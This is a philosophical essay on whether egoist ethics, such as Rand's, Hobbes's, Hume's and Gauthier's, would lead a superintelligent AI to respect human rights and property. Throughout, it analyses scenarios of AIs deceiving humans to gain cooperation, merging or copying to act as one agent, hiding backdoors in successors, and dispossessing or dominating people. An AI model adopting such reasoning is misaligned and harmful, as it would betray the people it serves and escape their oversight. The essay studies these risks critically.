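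Grace explains that if an obvious line separates one group from everyone else, robbing that group looks like a special case, and the others don't expect to be next. Grace therefore hopes for a wide variety of AIs and human-machine combinations, so that no obvious line exists, and for one legal system that covers them all from the start. Hanson similarly recommends letting artificial minds work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

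### Where AIs might draw the line

AIs might respect the rights only of agents above some level of ability. People keep contracts with each other but not with farm animals, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without recognizing that people owned most of the earth.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, thinks trade usually depends on whether two parties can coordinate, not on how equal they are. If people could make an agreement with mosquitoes, they would gladly supply stored blood in return for an end to bites. On this view, the natural dividing line is between those who can make and keep agreements and those who can't, which would put people on the same side as AIs. But Barnett's example assumes that wiping out mosquitoes would be difficult and damage the environment. A superintelligence might not face those problems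 in wiping out people, who also hold land it could use.

Filan suggests that AIs might come to rely on forms of agreement too complicated for people to understand. Assadi answers that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand how Amazon works, yet Amazon doesn't seize his stock. But they began under the same law, and the police would protect him if Amazon tried. Assadi contrasts this with nineteenth-century Tasmania, where European settlers shared no legal system with the Indigenous people, killed many of them in a brief war and took the island. He expects AIs to behave more like Amazon if they join the human economy gradually.

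A gradual start would help, but it wouldn't prevent AIs from drawing a new line later, perhaps with a law that taxed only biological humans. Such a law would alarm other AIs less than a massacre would, because its limits would be clear. Salib and Goldstein note that most foreigners and foreign companies can't vote, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. If people no longer produced anything, AIs would have no such gains to protect.

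People could also lose everything without anyone breaking the law. A reader asked Barnett about AIs that bought up farmland and used it for something other than farming. He replied that mass starvation would be terrible, but that AI would create enough wealth to support everyone through savings, welfare programs, charity and jobs for which customers prefer a human. Rand would have rejected the welfare programs because she opposed paying for them through taxes.

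### An AI without equals

All of this assumes there are several powerful AIs. Grace accepts that an agent stronger than everyone else combined wouldn't need to worry about the law. Assadi agrees, but puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software, which might produce such an agent, at only 5 to 10 percent. He bases this partly on other researchers' estimates of how fast software improves with research effort, and he calls those estimates extremely noisy.

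AIs could also act as a single agent. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests they might merge, or jointly build a successor to pursue their combined goals. Assadi doubts this would be easy, since each party could hide a back door in the successor. But a thousand copies of one AI with the same goal would hardly need such an agreement, and they wouldn't restrain each other any more than one AI restrains itself. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs an unlimited right to copy themselves partly for this reason.

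### Fear and principle

Hanson writes that powerful people keep to the law "because we fear the consequences of violating that peace." Glaucon gave much the same explanation of justice in the *Republic*. An AI that refrained from using force against humans for this reason would not be opposed to force itself, and would use it once other AIs became too weak to object or agreed to make an exception for humans.

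Rand claims that force fails by its nature, so it should fail even for an AI that has no equals, or whose equals approve of what it does. Assadi's argument comes closest to supporting her, because he thinks insecure property ruins production. But on his account, the damage comes from producers who fear for their own property, so robbing humans would do little harm to production if the AIs doing the producing still felt safe.

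Other AIs might well prefer a partner that avoided force on principle to one that avoided it out of fear, because they could still trust the principled one after it became stronger than them. This would give an AI a selfish reason to become the kind of agent Rand admired. But its partners would mainly care whether its principle protected them, so a principle of never using force against other AIs would reassure them nearly as well as one that also covered humans.

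## Whether rights rest on mutual gain or on the capacity to reason

Other AIs would restrain a powerful AI only while they were strong enough and willing. Rand thought that people have rights whether or not anyone enforces them, so she had to explain why even an unrivaled power should respect those rights. One possible explanation is that people accept limits on how they treat each other because everyone gains from those limits. Another is that rational beings have rights simply because they are rational.

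### Hobbes and the power to kill

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal by nature. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought people are even more equal in mind than in body, because practical wisdom comes from experience, and people gain about the same amount of experience in the same time. Nobody is safe from anyone else, so everyone has a reason to seek peace and submit to laws.

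Neither kind of equality would hold between people and a superintelligence. A weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep, but an AI doesn't have to sleep, and it can spread its copies out so that no one attack could reach them all. A million copies can also gain a million years of experience in one year.

Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that God has the right to rule because nobody can resist his power. He added that if any man had had such power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. No man has ever had it, so Hobbes used the case only to explain God's authority.

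### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought that rules of justice, especially those about property, exist because they are useful, and that they are useful only under certain conditions. If everyone had more than enough of everything, for example, nobody would need property. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, identifies rough equality of power as another condition.

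Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind to ever resist mistreatment or retaliate for it. He thought that people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures couldn't own property, because they would keep their possessions only as long as people let them.

Hume said the creatures were rational, so he evidently didn't think being able to reason was enough to give anyone a claim to justice.

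Annette Baier observes in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume describes the creatures' position in terms that seem social, such as command, obedience and possession, though he denies that the creatures belong to a society. Only rough equals belong to one, and their interests help determine its rules. People under a dominant AI might similarly run shops, sign leases and take each other to court. They would seem to live under the rule of law, but the AI could take back anything they owned whenever it liked.

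The creatures' only protection is what Hume called humanity, an unselfish preference for other people's happiness over their misery. Zagorac argues this isn't enough. People can feel humanity toward anyone, but they act on it mostly for those close to them, and they tend to assume that distant sufferers have someone nearer to help. Even those close to them can't rely on it, since people are, in Hume's view, naturally "very limited" in their kindness. He also treated generous acts as admirable rather than required, except in certain relationships, such as that between parent and child.

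An egoist AI would probably offer even less protection. In Hume's theory, other people's feelings affect us because sympathy makes us share them to some degree. An AI could predict exactly how frightened someone would be without being moved by it.

One of Hume's real examples was the European treatment of Native Americans. He wrote that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to Native Americans, and to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that Hume thought the Europeans were wrong, and the frequent wars described earlier show that Native Americans could make their resentment felt. A superintelligence would be less likely to misjudge its position, and if it concluded that humans could not make their resentment felt, it might be right.

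### Gauthier's bargain

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier developed the idea of mutual gain most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that purely self-interested people have reason to accept moral limits. In outline, he argued:

1. People gain more by cooperating than by each pursuing their own advantage without limit.
2. Others will cooperate only with someone they expect to keep to fair terms, even when breaking them would pay.
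3. People can tell, to some extent, who is disposed to keep to fair terms.
4. So it is rational to become such a person, and to act like one.

Gauthier added the condition that, roughly, people may not improve their own position before bargaining by making a future partner worse off. Someone who steals a neighbor's tools can't then count them as his own contribution to a joint business.

This looks like what Rand's defenders need, because it gives an egoist a reason to have principles and gives others a reason to avoid the prudent predator. But the egoist's reason is only as strong as its gains from cooperation. Suppose an AI would get 10 by leaving people alone, 12 by cooperating with them and 30 by taking their land. If it became disposed to treat people fairly, it would give up 18. By contrast, two equals who would each get 5 from fighting and 12 from cooperating would each gain 7 by cooperating.

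The third step is also doubtful for an AI. People might not be able to tell whether the AI was disposed to be fair or only pretending, so it could get their cooperation while that was useful and break the agreement later.

Gauthier wrote that cooperation can benefit everyone only if their abilities are roughly equal or complement each other. People benefit from horses, for example, without cooperating with them. When one party is much stronger, it may gain most by coercing the other, and Gauthier accepted that his theory then gives it no reason to hold back. If one society has warships and another has canoes, the same reasoning gives the first a reason to deal fairly only if that brings it more than conquest would. Gauthier also held that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

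He argued that people couldn't show the stronger party in such cases to be irrational, not that they should feel comfortable with the coercion. An AI that enslaved humanity might be monstrous by human standards without being mistaken about its own interests.

Complementary abilities would help people while an early AI still needed human labor. But an obligation that depends on mutual gain ends when the gain ends or when force becomes more profitable.

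An Objectivist can reject this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rand, unlike Hobbes, didn't think morality required a contract or was mainly about getting along with others. She thought a person alone on a desert island would still need morality.

### Rand's theory of rights

In "Man's Rights" (1963), Rand described rights as moral principles that set out what each person is free to do among others. The basic right is the right to life, which she understood as freedom to do whatever a rational being must do to support, further, fulfill and enjoy its own life. The right to property is a right to earn, keep and use things, but it doesn't entitle anyone to be given them. Other people respect these rights by not interfering.

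Rand thought that rights come from human nature, not from God or legislatures, because people survive by using their own judgment and need freedom to act on it. This argument doesn't depend on how strong anyone is. People living next to a superintelligence would need that freedom at least as much as anyone else.

But showing that people need freedom does not show that an AI has reason to leave them free. In the 2010 Cato Unbound exchange that began with the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen's *Why Ayn Rand?*, Long pointed out that eating him might be good for a shark, but that this gives him no reason to want the shark to succeed. Similarly, an AI could agree that freedom is good for people and see no reason to care.

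Rand's defenders can answer that this would be inconsistent. If the AI claims rights because it is a rational being, it has to grant them to other rational beings. This is a good answer to an AI that claims rights, but an AI that could easily defend itself might not bother to claim any, since people claim rights mostly because they need others to restrain themselves.

According to Long, some of Rand's defenders also treat rights as principles for designing a legal system, and hold that they apply only in an organized society with a government. On this view, the ban on initiating force would still apply everywhere, but people would have no *rights* against an AI unless they shared a government with it.

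The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that the philosopher Onkar Ghate uses to support this view. You live alone on a desert island and tame a pig, and someone from a neighboring tribe steals it. Ghate argues that without laws, the limits of your property rights are unclear. The encyclopedia replies that you and the tribe could talk and perhaps agree on some rules. Medieval merchants did much the same when they created their own commercial law and courts without government help. People and an AI could do it too, but only if the AI wanted an agreement, so human rights would again depend on mutual gain.

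### Reason as a threshold

A defender of Rand can also say that how much better the AI reasons doesn't affect its rights. The American philosopher John Rawls explained this kind of equality by noting that a point near the center of a circle is no more inside it than a point near the edge. Likewise, a brilliant physicist has no more right to her house than a neighbor who failed algebra has to his. If the ability to reason is what gives someone rights, a superintelligence has no more of them than a human does.

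The defender still has to explain why the line falls where it does. In *More on Animal Rights*, a reply to a reader of the Atlas Society's website, Kochhar (2010) says that a system of rights needs members who can respect it. Animals can't respect human rights, even if people grant them rights. People can understand and keep a rule against theft, so they pass this test, and they would still pass it however intelligent AIs became.

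This is probably the best place to draw the line from a human point of view, but an AI would still need a reason to care whether people can respect its rights. If the reason is that each side gains from the other's restraint, the argument rests on mutual gain again, and an AI that people can't harm gains nothing from their restraint.

The threshold also leads to difficult conclusions about humans who can't reason. Kochhar accepts most of them:

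- Unborn babies have no rights, because they are only potentially rational.
- Children have a right not to be physically harmed, because childhood is a natural and temporary stage and they will grow up to be rational.
- People who lose the ability to reason in old age, or lose it temporarily, keep their right to life.
- People born with cognitive disabilities so severe that they will never reason don't have the rights that others have.

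A newborn baby can't reason either, so its rights must rest on its potential, but Kochhar says potential isn't enough before birth. The last conclusion, that people too disabled to reason have no rights, is worse. Kochhar adds that most people wouldn't hurt someone with such a disability and that Objectivism condemns cruelty, but thinks the law can't ban cruelty to beings without rights. These people would then, like Hume's creatures, have only kindness to protect them.

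Tibor Machan, a philosopher influenced by Rand, tried to avoid this result by basing rights on what members of a species are normally like. In his view, a person who can't reason is still human, just as a broken chair is still a chair. His approach protects everyone Kochhar leaves out. It also protects people from an AI that tested them one at a time, because the AI would have to consider what humans in general can do. But an egoist AI would want to know why species membership matters, and Machan's answer relies on a way of classifying living things that the AI might not find useful.

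Even an AI that accepted human rights might treat adults as Rand thought parents should treat children. Children have rights, but their parents manage their property and make many of their decisions. An AI might conclude that, in a world full of superintelligences, adults were as unable as children to manage their own affairs. An Objectivist would object that a child's dependence is temporary and that an adult has a right to make his own mistakes. This objection would persuade the AI only if it agreed that human adults could still manage their own affairs in such a world.

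### Beings above us

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended strong individual rights, raised a harder problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether beings from another galaxy who stood to us as we are usually thought to stand to animals would be allowed to sacrifice us for their own benefit. He distinguished three kinds of moral status:

1. Nobody may sacrifice you for anyone else's sake.
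2. Beings above you may sacrifice you for their sake, but your equals may not.
3. Both your equals and beings above you may sacrifice you.

People usually assume that they have the first status and that animals have the third. Nozick suggested that people might instead have the second. They could then have all the rights they believe they have against one another, and a superior being could still be morally free to use them. Some religious people already believe something like this, that God may sacrifice people for his own purposes.

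The threshold view denies that there is a second threshold above human beings. A defender could ask anyone who disagrees what ability would create one. Reason makes a large difference because it lets people plan their lives, make promises and object when others mistreat them. Thinking faster or remembering more doesn't obviously make the same kind of difference. The challenge is reasonable, but people's failure to think of such an ability is weak evidence that none exists, because beings that lack an ability may be unable to conceive of it, as a deer can't conceive of reason.

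Southan, in *Why An Alien Invasion Is No Argument For Animal Rights*, notes that the usual comparison puts people in the animals' place but lets them keep their human minds. Cows suffer, but Southan thinks they don't feel the horror that people would feel on a farm run by aliens. People would understand what a superior being was doing to them and could argue against it. This makes the AI's treatment of people worse than people's treatment of cows, at least to anyone who cares about the victims.

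Southan also shows that a rule against *using* people would give them little protection. Vegans don't eat or wear animals, but farming and building still destroy the places where wild animals live. Aliens who followed the same rules could take all our crops, knock down our houses to build their own and fence us out. If people starved, the aliens could call it a side effect. They could also kill people who fought back and call that self-defense.

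Rand's theory offers more than this, because it includes a right to property. An AI that accepted the theory couldn't justify clearing a town by saying it had no wish to harm the inhabitants. But the right would protect them only if the AI believed they owned the town. Kochhar writes that a farmer may shoot a deer that eats his crops, rather than build a fence, because the deer has violated his property rights. A deer can't understand property, so it is odd to accuse it of violating anyone's rights. If an AI thought people were more like the deer than the farmer, it could treat anyone who came back to the town the same way.

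### Whether humans would count as rational

An AI that wanted to keep the threshold but exclude people could claim that they don't really reason. It might define reasoning by a standard that people do badly on, such as holding no contradictory beliefs, always acting on one's conclusions, or being able to inspect and correct one's own motives.

Aristotle, the philosopher Rand admired most, thought some people were slaves by nature. He said they could understand reason in others but didn't possess it themselves. He was wrong about them, and his theory was convenient for slave owners. An AI that wanted human land would have a similar motive to conclude that humans don't reason well enough to have rights.

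Rand's own description of reason makes such a finding hard to defend. She held that reasoning means forming concepts, drawing conclusions from evidence and choosing to keep thinking when it would be easier not to. People do all of this, if imperfectly, and have built sciences and machines by doing it. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, arguing that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. If he is right, an AI is ahead of people in speed and capacity but doesn't have a different kind of mind.

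If a person could in principle follow an AI's reasons for a decision but would need ten thousand years to do so, that person couldn't take part in making the decision. An AI could admit that people were rational and still find it pointless to reason with them about anything important to it. That would not by itself give the AI a right to their land, just as nobody may rob a neighbor because they can't follow an argument about quantum physics.

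Rand did not always follow this standard. After a 1974 lecture to cadets at West Point, someone asked her about the treatment of Native Americans. She replied that they had no right to the land that European settlers needed to respect, because they had lived in tribes and had no concept of property or individual rights. She also thought that people who brought civilization were entitled to take over the continent.

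She was wrong about the facts. Many Native American peoples recognized rights to fields, fishing places and hunting grounds, and the Cherokee adopted a written constitution more than ten years before the army removed most of them from their land. The remarks also conflict with her essay "Collectivized 'Rights'" (1963). She wrote there that a dictatorship has no rights as a nation, but its citizens keep their individual rights even if nobody recognizes them, and a conqueror may not violate those rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later suggested in a workshop that rights exist only in a society with some authority and a "formulated morality", which is closer to her West Point remarks.

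The West Point standard requires a people to have correct ideas about rights as well as the ability to reason, and an AI could easily argue that humans don't have those ideas. Nearly every government collects taxes, which Rand considered a use of force, and most people approve. If a society that misunderstands rights has no claim to its land, then by Rand's standards hardly any society has one. Her defenders would do better to reject her West Point remarks and say that the ability to reason is enough.

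### Huemer's dilemma about ends

Mutual gain gives an egoist a reason to respect other people only until they become too weak or useless. Basing rights on the capacity to reason gives people a claim that doesn't depend on their strength, but it isn't clear why an egoist should care about that claim.

Huemer put the second problem in a general form in the Cato Unbound exchange. Rand, like many defenders of individual rights, held that every person is an end in himself and not a means to other people's ends. But under egoism, only my own good matters to me for its own sake, so I should regard other people, like everything else in the world, as means to that good. In Huemer's view, nobody can hold that his own good is the only end in itself and also recognize other people as ends in themselves.

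An egoist could reply that each person is an end only *for himself*. Huemer thinks this ruins the argument for rights. On this view, each person should treat himself as an end and everyone else as a means, which gives him no reason not to rob them. An AI could accept that a human is an end for himself and still take his property.

Badhwar and Long answer by rejecting Huemer's picture of a person's good. Badhwar argues that Rand's egoism, like Aristotle's, is what the philosopher Julia Annas calls a "formal" egoism. The agent's final goal is still her own happiness, but happiness consists partly in regard for others. A just person gives others their due because it is their due. Doing so is also part of living well, so she doesn't have to choose between their good and her own.

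Long makes a similar point about murder. The philosopher David Schmidtz objected that murder is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim, not because it makes the murderer's life less fulfilling. Long agrees that if these were separate harms, it would be perverse to put the murderer's first. But he thinks they aren't separate, because what the murderer does to the victim is part of what the murderer does to himself.

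This is the best reply to Huemer, and it doesn't depend on the victim's strength. If treating rational beings justly is part of a good life for any rational being, then it is part of a good life for an AI that could crush them. But as with Glaucon's dilemma, the reply works only if living well means more than staying alive. Justice must also be part of a good life for the AI, and it isn't obvious how anyone would find out whether it is. Huemer asks whether any test would show that flourishing includes never initiating force. Long relies on what he calls Aristotelian dialectic, which starts from people's considered beliefs and tries to make them consistent. An AI that started from different beliefs might reach a different idea of a good life. Long also thinks Rand needed to give more weight to the social nature of reason, but an AI's society might not include us.

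Long considers another reply, which he traces to the followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, that it may be in an egoist's interest to learn to care about others for their own sake. He rejects this because someone who succeeded would no longer be judging everything by its results for himself. An AI might still benefit from making this change while it needed people's trust, and once it cared about them, it would have a reason not to change back. But if it was already dominant, it would have no selfish reason to start caring.

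Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* describes a different approach, Rasmussen's. He thinks that people's interests can really conflict, but that they have basic rights anyway because rights let people with different goods live together in peace. This seems to suit people and AIs, whose goods might differ a great deal. However, Long worries that Rasmussen makes rights a guide for writing laws and not for personal conduct, which could leave each individual with only a practical reason to care about anyone else's rights. For a dominant AI, that reason would again be mutual gain.

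In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Badhwar and Long concede that even their own version of egoism has a problem. They imagine someone who spitefully steps on another person's gouty toes. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because spite and injustice are bad for the person who acts on them. But it is unjust only because it hurts the victim. If someone stepped on the toes to cure the gout, and it worked, it wouldn't be unjust. That is why we should apologize to the victim and not to ourselves. They conclude that we should respect people's rights mainly because people are ends in themselves, rather than for the sake of our own happiness.

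An AI that accepted this would have a reason to spare people before it considered its own good. If it didn't, it would have no reason to think robbing them was unjust, and Badhwar and Long's argument that injustice is bad for the unjust wouldn't apply to what it did.
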